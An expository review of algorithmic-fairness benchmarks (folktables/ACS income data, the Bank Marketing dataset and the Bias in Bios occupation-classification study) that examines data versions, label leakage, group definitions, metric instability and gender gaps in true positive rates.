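Results varied less over time than from place to place. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the demographic parity difference between white and Black people stayed almost constant. The same was true after they applied each of the three fairness methods, and when they measured the TPR gap instead.

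*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* offers a possible reason. The test suggests that, within a state, the main change over the years is in the share of people with a positive label. If high earners in 2018 resemble those of 2014 and there are just more of them, a model will find the same proportion of them in each group as before, and the TPR gap will not change. The fixed threshold may also explain part of the decline in accuracy, because more people pass $50,000 as wages rise, and an old model will predict too few high earners.

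Those four years included no recession. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, used the survey's employment data over a longer period, from 2013 to 2024, leaving out 2020. They compared retraining a model at fixed intervals with leaving the original model alone, and measured the gap in false positive rates between white and Black people. Averaged over 29 states, retraining narrowed the gap by 0.69 points when every row counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when they weighted each row by the number of people it represents, even though the predictions were identical.

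Retraining raised the false positive rate for Black people by 0.56 points without weights and 1.06 points with them, so the apparent improvement in the unweighted figures came with more errors for the disadvantaged group. Ceross and Zhu capped the number of records, so these figures are not national estimates, but they show that weighting can determine whether a gap seems to grow or shrink.

### Does newer data have a larger gap?

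The gap in true positive rate (TPR) between white and Black people was larger on ACSIncome for 2018 than on the reconstruction of Adult, despite more data and two decades of social change. On ACSIncome, the gradient-boosted model correctly identified 66.5% of white high earners and 51.7% of Black ones, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 11.5 points on the reconstruction.

Ding and colleagues use this comparison to argue against the idea that larger and more representative datasets will make disparities disappear. That idea has some support in face recognition, where a model can in principle get every answer right, so better data can bring every group's error rate towards zero. But no model can predict income perfectly from ten features. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot both have equal error rates across groups and be calibrated. If a calibrated model gives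 people a 70% chance of a high income, 70% of those people in each group have one.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that disparities grew between 1994 and 2018. The two datasets come from different surveys, and by 2018 $50,000 had moved closer to the middle of the income distribution, where gaps tend to be larger. The older figure is also imprecise. If the test set was as large as in the threshold experiment, the 46.5% is based on about 160 Black high earners and has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, more than twice the 3.3-point difference between the two gaps. Both groups' true positive rates were higher in the newer data.

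### Limits of folktables

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) points out that the package ignores the survey's weights. The package also ignores a second set of weights, which the Census Bureau provides for calculating uncertainty, and treats members of a household as unrelated records. According to the datasheet in *Retiring Adult*, anyone who wants to describe the US population has to take the weights into account. Most fairness researchers leave them out, and *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes this as standard for these tasks. Leaving them out may do little harm when comparing methods on the same rows, but Ceross and Zhu's result is a reason to check.

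Small groups remain a problem despite the millions of rows. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) describes a simulated survey of 1% of Nebraska's population that sampled each racial group in proportion to its size. The income estimate was accurate enough for the state as a whole, but the errors were larger for Native American, Black and Asian people than for white people. Fairness tests on single states have the same problem. Ding and colleagues caution that testing a method on data with very few members of a group can give the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

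All of the data and the racial categories come from the United States, so the variation between states doesn't show how a method would perform in another country. Using a newer survey also doesn't make the prediction task more realistic. A positive prediction on ACSIncome still doesn't lead to anyone getting a loan or a job, and on ACSTravelTime it means a long commute, which few people would consider a benefit. Ding and colleagues intend the tasks for comparing methods and advise against using them on their own to study inequality.

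## What does Bank Marketing predict, and whom does it treat as disadvantaged?

Bank Marketing records how clients of a Portuguese bank responded when its staff offered them a term deposit, which is savings that earn interest if left in the bank for a fixed period. *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing* (Moro, Cortez and Rita, 2014) reports that staff phoned the clients on a list, and if a client rang about something else in the meantime, they made the offer then. They often had to speak to a client more than once. Each row describes one client and the last of these calls.

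In the most common version, which has 45,211 rows, about 12% of clients signed up, so a program that predicted "no" for everyone would be right 88% of the time. The features include the client's age, job, marital status, education and loans, and details of the current campaign and any earlier one.

Bank Marketing has no column for gender or race. Moro and colleagues started with 150 features, including the client's gender, but left some features out of the public files to protect privacy. Fairness researchers have had to choose a sensitive attribute from the remaining features.

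Sources give different dates for the public data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates it from May 2008 to November 2010. Le Quy and colleagues give May 2008 to June 2013, which is the period of the 52,944 calls in the 2014 study. *fairret* (2023), which presents a way of adding fairness penalties to training, gives the same longer period. It also gives the number of calls as 41,108, but the file has 41,188.

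The period includes the financial crisis. In Moro and colleagues' model, the most important feature was Euribor, a benchmark interest rate for loans between banks. Clients were more likely to sign up when the rate was low, perhaps because a recession made them want to save. Six of the features describing the clients ranked at the bottom.

### Four files and a fifth row count

The repository offers two versions of the data, each with a smaller random sample for slow algorithms.

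| File | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| bank-full | 45,211 | 16 |
| bank | 10% sample of bank-full | 16 |
| bank-additional-full | 41,188 | 20 |
| bank-additional | 4,119 | 20 |

The "additional" files, which are newer, leave out the client's account balance and add five national economic indicators, including Euribor and consumer confidence. The repository gives no reason why the newer full file has 4,023 fewer rows. Fairlearn distributes the older full file.

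Many fairness papers report 30,488 rows, which matches none of the four files because incomplete records have been deleted. The newer files use "unknown" where the bank lacked a detail about a client, such as education or whether the client had defaulted on a loan. According to *Bank Marketing (with social/economic context)* (2014), the notes that Moro and colleagues released with these files, researchers can treat "unknown" as its own category, delete the rows or fill in the gaps. An older data loader in AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, treats every "unknown" as a missing value. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Singh, Varshney and colleagues discarded 10,700 records with missing values, leaving 30,488. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) reports the same number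 after "default pre-processing", and d'Aloisio and Moussa still used it in 2026.

The deletion raises the base rate of sign-ups from 11.3% in the full file to about 12.7%, because only about 7% of the deleted clients signed up. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping all 41,188 rows, and describes the file as having no missing values.

Deleting incomplete rows from the older file would remove far more rows. AIF360's second loader, which reads that file, keeps all 45,211 rows by default but only 7,842 if the user chooses to drop incomplete ones. Most of the loss probably comes from the column for the previous campaign's result, because the bank had no result for clients it had never contacted. The newer files mark these clients "nonexistent" in that column, so it doesn't make their rows count as incomplete.

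### The length of the call gives the answer away

One feature is the length of the last call in seconds. People who aren't interested tend to hang up quickly, while signing up takes time. Le Quy and colleagues found that 98.5% of clients said no when the call lasted less than two minutes, and 48.4% said yes when it lasted more than ten.

The bank doesn't know how long a call will last until it ends, and by then it already has the client's answer. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that a feature carries information about the label that would not be available when the prediction is needed. In the notes they released, Moro and colleagues advise researchers to discard call duration if they want a realistic model and to keep it only for benchmarking. That exception is reasonable for comparing the accuracy of learning algorithms, but it suits fairness research poorly because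 the bank has no decision left to make once the duration is known.

AIF360's loader for the older file drops call duration by default, while its loader for the newer file keeps it. Two papers can therefore both use AIF360's "Bank Marketing" even though one predicts whom to call and the other infers the result partly from how long the call lasted. *fairret* also keeps duration, but drops five other features, three about the previous campaign and two about the date.

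Most fairness papers also split the data at random, so they train and test a model on calls from the same months. Moro and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen subscriber a higher score than a randomly chosen non-subscriber. Their best model, which didn't use the length of the current call, scored 0.929 on a random split of the first four years. When they tested it on the following year, retraining it as new results came in, it scored 0.794. The drop came partly from having chosen the features with the earlier data, and probably also from changes in the economy.

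Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models on clients last contacted between January and August and tested them on those contacted between September and December. The share of clients who signed up was 11.3% in the first group and 19.8% in the second. For some models, accuracy dropped by 10% to 15%, and fairness also worsened.

### Which clients count as disadvantaged?

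Age is the most common sensitive attribute, but researchers divide clients by age in different ways. Some compare clients under 25 with everyone else, as Singh and colleagues and d'Aloisio and Moussa do. Others follow the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, which compares clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, a group that combines students with pensioners and makes up 4.4% of the older file. AIF360's older code calls clients aged 25 and over "privileged", but its documentation now limits that term to clients aged 25 to 59. The survey, which AIF360 cites, also treats 60-year-olds as privileged.

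Whichever cut-off they use, researchers usually call the smaller group disadvantaged or "unprivileged", even though clients in that group are more likely to sign up. The table shows figures from Singh and colleagues for two parts of the 30,488 rows, and from *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Kingsman, 2021) for all 41,188.

| Clients | Group called disadvantaged | Signed up | Signed up among everyone else |
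|---|---|---|---|
| Last contacted January–August (25,698) | Under 25 | 18.75% | 11.1% |
| Last contacted September–December (4,790) | Under 25 | 57.3% | 19.0% |
| All (41,188) | Under 25 or over 60 | 33.9% | 10.1% |

Kingsman's table appears to swap the last two rates. Only 11.3% of all clients signed up, so the group with a rate of 33.9% can make up only about 5% of them. Clients aged 25 to 60 are far more numerous than that, so the 33.9% must belong to the other group. The 57.3% is less certain than the other figures because it is based on only about 100 young people.

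The cut-off at 25 seems to come from a different dataset. According to a comment in AIF360's older code, clients are divided by age in the same way as for German Credit, a set of 1,000 bank customers whom the bank rated as good or bad credit risks. Younger customers do worse in German Credit. Le Quy and colleagues found that 42.1% of those aged 25 or under had a bad rating, compared with 27.2% of older customers. In Bank Marketing, the younger group does better.

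Le Quy and colleagues define the demographic parity difference as the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, so a positive value means discrimination against the disadvantaged group and a negative value means "reverse discrimination". In the 41,188-row file, the difference for the labels is about −24 points. Papers that take the absolute value, including d'Aloisio and Moussa's, report only the size of the gap, so a reader may assume that a fairness method helped young clients when it gave them fewer positive predictions.

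Even the direction of the gap can depend on the model. Singh and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the January–August data. Before they applied any fairness method, two were biased against young clients and two against older ones. Only about 3% of the clients in this data were under 25, or roughly 150 in each of the five test folds, so a few dozen predictions could greatly change the measured bias.

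Le Quy and colleagues write that age and marital status have no effect on the label, because their Bayesian network for Bank Marketing contains no path from either to it. In the network, the label depends directly on only call duration, month and the result of the previous campaign. The conclusion about age is hard to reconcile with the fact that one group defined by age signs up more than three times as often as everyone else. The algorithm that built the network penalises every added link, and this group, which contains 4.4% of clients, may be too small to outweigh the penalty.

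Grouping clients by marital status produces hardly any disparity. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* compares married clients, who are 60.4% of the total, with single and divorced ones. Its logistic regression is 91.1% accurate and has a demographic parity difference of 1.8 points. Kingsman's logistic regression is 91.0% accurate on its training data, but its demographic parity difference between age groups is 21.7 points. A fairness method could therefore reduce disparity a lot when clients are grouped by age and hardly at all when they are grouped by marital status.

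*fairret* uses age and marital status but leaves out education, on the grounds that treating clients differently by education might be justifiable here. Other researchers have used job, whose 12 categories include "student" and "retired". Those two categories make job a proxy for age, at least for many of the youngest and oldest clients.

### When a positive prediction means a sales call

Fairness metrics usually treat a positive prediction as a benefit, but in Bank Marketing it means the bank expects a client to buy, so the client gets a sales call.

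Moro and colleagues designed their model to help a bank make fewer calls, not to give more people an offer. The bank was already calling every client in its database. By phoning only the half whom the model scored highest, it could still reach about 79% of those who would sign up. They list less stress and intrusion for clients among the benefits, so on that view a client gains from a negative prediction.

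Some clients did want the deposit, and one of the stronger predictors of a sale was how far the interest rate on offer exceeded the national average. If the bank halved its calls, it would no longer reach about a fifth of the willing clients, and those left out could fairly complain if most of them were in one age group. But the bank also had its own reasons for selling. Moro and colleagues report that the crisis had put Portuguese banks under strong pressure to attract long-term deposits.

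The fairness metrics therefore have unusual meanings on this dataset. Demographic parity requires the bank to phone the same share of each age group. Equal opportunity requires it to phone the same share of the clients in each group who would subscribe, and equalized odds also requires it to phone the same share of those who would not.

Demographic parity is the hardest of these to defend, because the age groups sign up at very different rates. Even with perfect predictions, a bank that had to call 11.3% of each group could reach at most a third of the willing clients in the group that researchers call disadvantaged. It would also have to call some uninterested people aged 25 to 60.

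Such a sacrifice makes sense in some datasets because the labels themselves are suspect. For example, a bank's past lending decisions may reflect its staff's prejudice. In Bank Marketing, the label is the client's own answer, and the bank had not selected in advance whom to ask, so there is less reason to override these labels than lending decisions. The answer may still depend on who made the call, since the agent's experience was another strong predictor.

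Kingsman's experiments show that fairness criteria can make a model much less useful on these data. They limited the demographic parity difference, the TPR gap and the difference in overall error rates between age groups to 1 point each, and accuracy fell by about 24%. A program that predicted "no" for everyone would be about 89% accurate and would meet the first two criteria perfectly, but it would fail the third because it would misclassify 33.9% of one group and 10.1% of the other.

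A short calculation explains the conflict. Let $q$ be the share of each group that gets a positive prediction and $t$ the true positive rate, both equal across groups, and let $p$ be a group's base rate. The group's error rate is the share of people missed plus the share wrongly selected:

$$p(1-t) + (q - pt) = q + p(1 - 2t)$$

If the base rates differ, the error rates can match only when $t = 1/2$. To satisfy all three criteria exactly, the model must then miss half of the willing clients in each group.

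### Nine papers, seven versions of the data

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, tested whether these differences in preparation affect which model looks fairest. For nine papers that used Bank Marketing, they recorded which version of the data each paper used, which attribute it treated as sensitive and how it divided that attribute into groups. Between them, the papers used both full files and treated age, job or marital status as sensitive, with one using both age and job. Those that used age split it in three different ways between them. The nine papers had seven different combinations of these choices, which Simson and colleagues call scenarios.

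They then trained the same 13 models in every scenario. Twelve were the standard models in AutoGluon, a program that automates machine learning, and the other was a logistic regression. They used 10 random splits of the data and averaged the results.

For each scenario, they ranked the models twice. The first ranking was by F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. The second was by what they call equalized odds difference, although their formula includes only the TPR gap. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the rankings were between scenarios. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, the correlation is

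$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Rank in scenario 1 | Rank in scenario 2, if rankings mostly agree | Rank in scenario 2, if rankings are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
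| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with scenario 1 | | 0.8 | 0 |

In the third column, four models move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. In the last column they add up to 20, and the correlation is zero. Someone who chose model B for its fairness in scenario 1 would have the least fair model in scenario 2.

The real F1 rankings were similar across scenarios, with a mean correlation of 0.747. The TPR gap rankings had a mean correlation of 0.04, and some pairs of scenarios had negative correlations. In one run, the second-fairest model in one scenario was the second least fair in another. A developer who relied on a published comparison would probably choose a model that was also accurate in other scenarios, but the comparison would predict the model's fairness ranking there little better than chance.

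This is strong evidence that "Bank Marketing" is not a single fairness test, but it doesn't show that every choice in preparing the data matters equally. Some scenarios use different sensitive attributes, and there is no reason to expect the model that treats married and unmarried clients most alike to also be the fairest by age. Disagreement between those scenarios is less worrying than disagreement between two ways of dividing the same clients by age, and the mean of 0.04 combines both kinds of disagreement.

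Chance probably also plays a part. Within a scenario, the F1 scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.20 on average, but their TPR gaps differed by only 0.10, so it takes less noise to reorder the models by fairness. The TPR gap also counts only people who signed up, and the smaller age group contains only a few hundred of them. Simson and colleagues found that rankings by demographic parity difference were more stable, though still not reliable, and attribute this greater stability to the metric's use of everyone in the test data. Their main experiment compares different scenarios, not repeated splits of the same one, so it can't separate the effect of preparation from that of chance.

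The 13 models were ordinary classifiers, with no fairness method applied. In a follow-up, Simson and colleagues took the methods from a 2019 comparison led by Sorelle Friedler, most of which are designed to improve fairness, and ran them on the same seven scenarios. They ranked the methods by accuracy and by disparate impact, the ratio of the groups' shares of positive predictions. The fairness rankings were again unstable. This test is closer to the comparisons that fairness researchers publish, and it shows that the instability isn't limited to the TPR gap.

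Seven scenarios is a low estimate of the variety in these nine papers, because Simson and colleagues did not count differences in the other features. Their own features were all the columns except the sensitive attribute, including call duration. It is an open question whether the rankings would be more or less stable without call duration.

### What papers leave out about their data

Readers often can't tell which version of a dataset a paper used. Simson and colleagues examined 280 uses of datasets across 142 fairness papers, most of which used several. Of these uses, 262 involved training a model to make predictions. The papers, their appendices and any code gave too little information to identify the label in 16% of those 262 cases and the sensitive attribute in 9%. Readers would have to guess which features were used in 34 cases and would have too little information to identify them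 in another 98, together about half of the 262. Code for the analysis was available for only 39% of the 280 uses.

The same paper shows that researchers also simplify other datasets without much discussion. COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants in Florida, has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six.

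Documentation makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them. Of 22 papers that used German Credit, 10 reported taking each person's sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

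## What did the Bias in Bios study find about gender?

De-Arteaga and colleagues created Bias in Bios to test whether a program that predicts people's occupations from their online biographies makes different mistakes about men and women. Recruiters often read candidates' websites to find out what they currently do, and software could do this for them. But if it recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, women would miss out on openings for surgeons without anyone intending it.

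### How the researchers collected the biographies

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The researchers searched 16 of its collections, dating from 2014 to 2018, for English lines that began with two capitalised words, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's standard list, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 occupations that were most common in a small part of the archive and merged some titles, so an economics professor counts as a professor. They treated biographies as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict, so two different attorneys called John Smith could count as one person.

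Of the dataset's 397,340 biographies, 118,400 are of professors and 1,406 are of rappers. The median biography is about 72 words long. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, so the classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text.

The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns in each biography. These pronouns probably match how the subjects describe themselves, because people usually write such biographies in the third person about themselves or someone they know, but the researchers could not check who wrote each one. They acknowledge that recording only two genders leaves out people who are neither.

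Microsoft, where several of the researchers worked, published a program that rebuilds the dataset from the archive in about four days on a computer with 64 processor cores. As a result, copies of the dataset differ in size. *Null It Out* (2020), which tests a way of removing gender information from a classifier's input, uses 393,423 biographies and reports that another 5,557 had disappeared from the web. That implies an original total of about 399,000, not 397,340. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, has 396,189.

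*Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports the number of women and men in each of the 28 occupations, and its counts add up to 393,423. The table gives the counts for some of these occupations.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 92.7% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 90.9% |
| Model | 6,214 | 1,288 | 82.8% |
| Psychologist | 11,385 | 6,910 | 62.2% |
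| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 50.8% |
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45.1% |
| Attorney | 12,494 | 20,113 | 38.3% |
| Software engineer | 1,089 | 5,817 | 15.8% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 14.9% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 9.7% |

Women are a slight majority of physicians here but 49.4% of physicians in the training data described in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022), so which gender is the minority can depend on the copy of the dataset.

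De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, with the same mix of occupations in each part. The test set is large, but some groups in it are very small. The dataset has 136 female rappers, so about 34 would be in the test set. If a classifier recognised half of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 17 percentage points.

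### Three ways of turning a biography into numbers

The researchers compared three representations of the text, because a bias that appeared in only one might be a quirk of that technique.

The simplest representation is a bag of words. Each word in the vocabulary has a position in a list, with a 1 if the biography contains it and a 0 if it doesn't. This discards word order and repetition. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word counts for or against each occupation.

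The second uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The researchers took ready-made embeddings from fastText, a system trained on another part of Common Crawl. They averaged the embeddings of the words in each biography and gave the average to a logistic regression.

The third is a recurrent neural network, which reads the embeddings in order, both forwards and backwards, so that its representation of each word takes in the words around it. Let $h_t$ be that representation for the word at position $t$. The network gives each word an attention weight $\alpha_t$ and adds up the results:

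$$x = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Words with larger weights influence the prediction more. In a biography of Bill Gates, for instance, the words "software" and "architect" had very large weights, and the network predicted "software engineer".

### The gap follows the share of women

For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the TPR gap, the women's rate minus the men's. The 28 gaps correlated strongly with the share of women in each occupation, both with the original text and after scrubbing, which removes first names, gendered pronouns and titles.

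| Representation | Correlation with original text | Correlation after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In occupations where most people are men, the classifiers generally recognised women less often than men, and the reverse was true where most are women. A correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the share of women, but not how large the gaps are. It also counts each occupation equally, however many biographies it has, so rappers affect the result as much as professors.

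The figures for surgeons and physicians in the table above suggest why this happens. Among women, physicians outnumber surgeons by about 10 to 1, while among men the ratio is only 1.7 to 1. When a biography mentions hospitals and patients but could describe either occupation, a classifier trained to maximize accuracy requires much stronger evidence to predict "surgeon" for a woman than for a man. So it will miss a larger share of the female surgeons, even if their biographies are otherwise just like the men's.

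Other researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with new models in *Null It Out*. The correlations were 0.894 for a bag of words, 0.896 for fastText and 0.883 for BERT, a more advanced language model. But individual occupations can be exceptions. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained a bag-of-words model that recognised women more often than men among filmmakers, architects and pastors, although most people in all three occupations are men.

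To summarise the 28 gaps in one number, later papers often use the root mean square (RMS):

$$\text{RMS gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y} \text{Gap}_y^2}$$

Squaring the gaps keeps those in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight. In *Null It Out*, the RMS gap was 20.3 points for the bag of words and 18.4 for each of the other two.

Large language models also have gender gaps. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to name each person's profession. The model was right for 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men, a difference of 7.2 points, but the RMS gap was much larger, at 28.5 points. That gap isn't directly comparable with the older figures because the paper used a reduced version of the dataset, and random error in small groups inflates an RMS gap.

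### Why a lower true positive rate shrinks a group's share

De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the TPR gap because it determines how the gender balance changes when a classifier selects people. Suppose an occupation has $N$ people, of whom a share $\pi$ are women, and the classifier correctly classifies a share $t_w$ of the women and $t_m$ of the men.

It then correctly identifies $N\pi t_w$ women and $N(1-\pi)t_m$ men. Dividing the first number by the total gives the share of women among the people it correctly identifies:

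$$\pi' = \frac{\pi\, t_w}{\pi\, t_w + (1-\pi)\, t_m}$$

The denominator is the true positive rate for the whole occupation, which is an average of $t_w$ and $t_m$. If $t_w$ is lower than $t_m$, it is also lower than this average. The ratio of $t_w$ to the average is then less than 1, so multiplying $\pi$ by it gives a number smaller than $\pi$.

This step doesn't require women to be a minority. The paper's theorem adds that condition because the change worsens an existing imbalance only when women are the minority. If women were 80% of an occupation and had the lower true positive rate, selection would bring the two groups closer to equal numbers.

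Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, and the bag-of-words classifier recognises 54.5% of them, compared with 71% of the men. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women's share would fall from 14.6% of all surgeons to 11.6% of those it found. The 16.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test set contains nearly 500 female surgeons.

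The theorem covers only people the classifier identifies correctly. A recruiter searching for surgeons would also see people it had wrongly labelled as surgeons, who could make the list more or less balanced.

The researchers connect this result to the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea that people have a duty to avoid harming others in ways that build on an earlier injustice and make it worse. On this view, a classifier that shrinks the share of women among surgeons is wrong for an additional reason if discrimination is part of why there are so few. Researchers can use the biographies to show that a classifier shrinks this share, but not to explain why surgery has so few women.

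### What happens if selection is repeated

De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated a series of selections in which the people correctly identified in one round are the only candidates in the next. The effect is easiest to see in the ratio of women to men. From the formula above, each round multiplies it by the ratio of the true positive rates:

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{1-\pi_{t+1}} = \frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} \times \frac{t_w}{t_m}$$

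For surgeons, the multiplier is 54.5/71, or about 0.77. If it stayed the same in every round, women's share would fall as follows:

| Rounds of selection | Women's share of surgeons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 9.2% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 1.2% |

The researchers' simulation used the recurrent network, and the gap changed from round to round. They fitted a straight line, $\text{Gap} = \beta_1\pi + \beta_0$, to the gaps in the 28 occupations and used it to predict the gap for each new share of women. Because the line slopes upwards, the gap against women widens as their share falls, which would usually speed up the decline.

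The formula printed in the paper appears to contain a sign error. It writes the men's true positive rate as the women's rate plus the gap, but the paper defines the gap as the women's rate minus the men's, so the gap should be subtracted. Under the printed formula, the men's rate for surgeons would be 38% instead of 71%, and women's share would rise to 19.7% after one round. The researchers report that the imbalances grew, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the simulation.

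The same gap can also give different multipliers. A gap of −20 points gives a multiplier of 0.75 if the rates are 60% and 80%, but 0.78 if they are 70% and 90%. The researchers therefore drew a band of possible outcomes for each starting share.

The simulation illustrates how a small disadvantage can accumulate, but it is not a forecast. The straight line compares different occupations at one time, and surgeons might not come to resemble software engineers or rappers if their share of women changed. The simulation also adds no one to the pool, whereas real professions gain members every year. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the biographies to study a feedback loop that is easier to run in practice, in which researchers repeatedly train language models on synthetic text and measure the TPR gaps along the way.

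### Swapping the pronouns

A TPR gap can arise even if a classifier ignores pronouns, because men's and women's biographies may differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of explicit gender words, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the first names in the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender. This changed the predictions for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with the word-embedding classifier and 4.6% with the recurrent network.

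The test resembles an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with invented résumés and varied only the names. The Bias in Bios test isolates gender slightly less well, because the original biographies still had first names and the swapped ones didn't, so the missing names may explain some of the changes. The Bias in Bios researchers also point out that their test doesn't show what would happen if the person were of the other gender, since much else in the biography might also differ.

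The changes often followed stereotypes. The table lists the most common cases in which the bag-of-words classifier predicted the wrong occupation with the original gender words and the right one after the swap.

| Person | Actual occupation | Prediction before the swap | Reported percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Rapper | Model | 14.7% |
| Woman | Pastor | Teacher | 8.5% |
| Woman | Software engineer | Professor | 6.5% |
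| Woman | Surgeon | Professor | 4.8% |
| Woman | Surgeon | Physician | 3.8% |
| Man | Paralegal | Attorney | 7.1% |
| Man | Interior designer | Architect | 4.7% |
| Man | Dietitian | Professor | 4.3% |
| Man | Interior designer | Photographer | 3.5% |
| Man | Yoga teacher | Teacher | 3.3% |

The paper defines each percentage as a share of the people whose occupation the classifier got right only after the swap, but that can't be correct. Before the swap, the classifier must have given each male yoga teacher in that group one of 27 wrong occupations, so the most common one would account for at least 3.7% of the group, yet the highest figure the table lists for them is 3.3%. The figures make more sense as shares of everyone of that gender in the occupation. The test set has about 34 female rappers, for example, and 5 out of 34 is 14.7%. On that reading, the two errors listed for female surgeons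 affect 8.6% of them, about half the size of the 16.5-point gap.

*What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga et al., 2019), a follow-up by the same team, examined a simple neural network trained on the biographies. "She" and "her" had large negative weights for "surgeon", while "he" had a positive weight.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applies a more tightly controlled version of the test to large language models. It used biographies without names or gendered pronouns, 135 of women and 135 of men from each occupation, and inserted each of 470 first names into all of them. With a small version of Llama 3.1, the more feminine the name, the less often the model correctly identified pastors (a correlation of −0.55) and the more often it correctly identified dietitians (0.68). In one example, the model correctly classified a pastor's biography when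 the name was Luis or Logan, but predicted "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. Since only the name changed, it must have caused the difference.

### What scrubbing achieved

Scrubbing deletes the person's first name and 11 words: "he", "she", "his", "her", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". De-Arteaga and colleagues retrained and retested all three kinds of classifier on the scrubbed text. The TPR gaps shrank, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Romanov and colleagues measured the effect of scrubbing on their own network, averaging the results of four runs.

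| | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| RMS gender gap | 17.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Largest gender gap | 51.1 points | 38.5 points |
| True positive rate, averaged over occupations | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| RMS gap between white and non-white people | 5.1 points | 4.9 points |

Scrubbing removed about a third of the RMS gender gap and barely reduced accuracy. It hardly affected the racial gap, which is less certain because the researchers had to infer race from names. The small drop in accuracy makes sense if most biographies describe the person's work clearly enough that predictions rarely depend on the pronouns.

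But nearly two-thirds of the gap remained, and it still tended to favour the majority gender in each occupation (correlations of 0.71 to 0.74). Repeated selection would therefore keep reducing the minority gender's share, but more slowly.

### Where the remaining gender information comes from

If men's and women's biographies within an occupation differed only in pronouns, titles and first names, removing these words would make the two groups' biographies look alike. A classifier would then have equal true positive rates for both groups, and nobody could guess a person's gender from the remaining text more accurately than chance.

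De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation so that occupation would not reveal gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They report taking this sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, after dropping those with too few of either. But only 15 occupations have that many of both in the training data later tabulated in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*. The exact accuracies are therefore hard to reproduce, though Chen, Ji and Evans found support for the general result. When they set the weights of all explicit gender words in their bag-of-words model to zero, swapping those words no longer had any effect, but most occupations still had a TPR gap.

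To find which words their network used to predict gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues added up the attention it gave to each word. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently received the most. In every occupation, the occupation classifier also gave more attention to "women" when it was trained on scrubbed text than when it was trained on unscrubbed text. The researchers conclude that the classifier used such words as proxies for gender.

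Part of that increase may occur because the attention weights in a biography always add up to 1, so deleting "she" and "her" leaves more attention for the other words, whatever they mean. A comparison with words unrelated to gender would show how much of the increase is specific to the proxies. Attention to gender doesn't always produce a gap in true positive rates, since the network gave some weight to "women" even in occupations where those rates were nearly equal.

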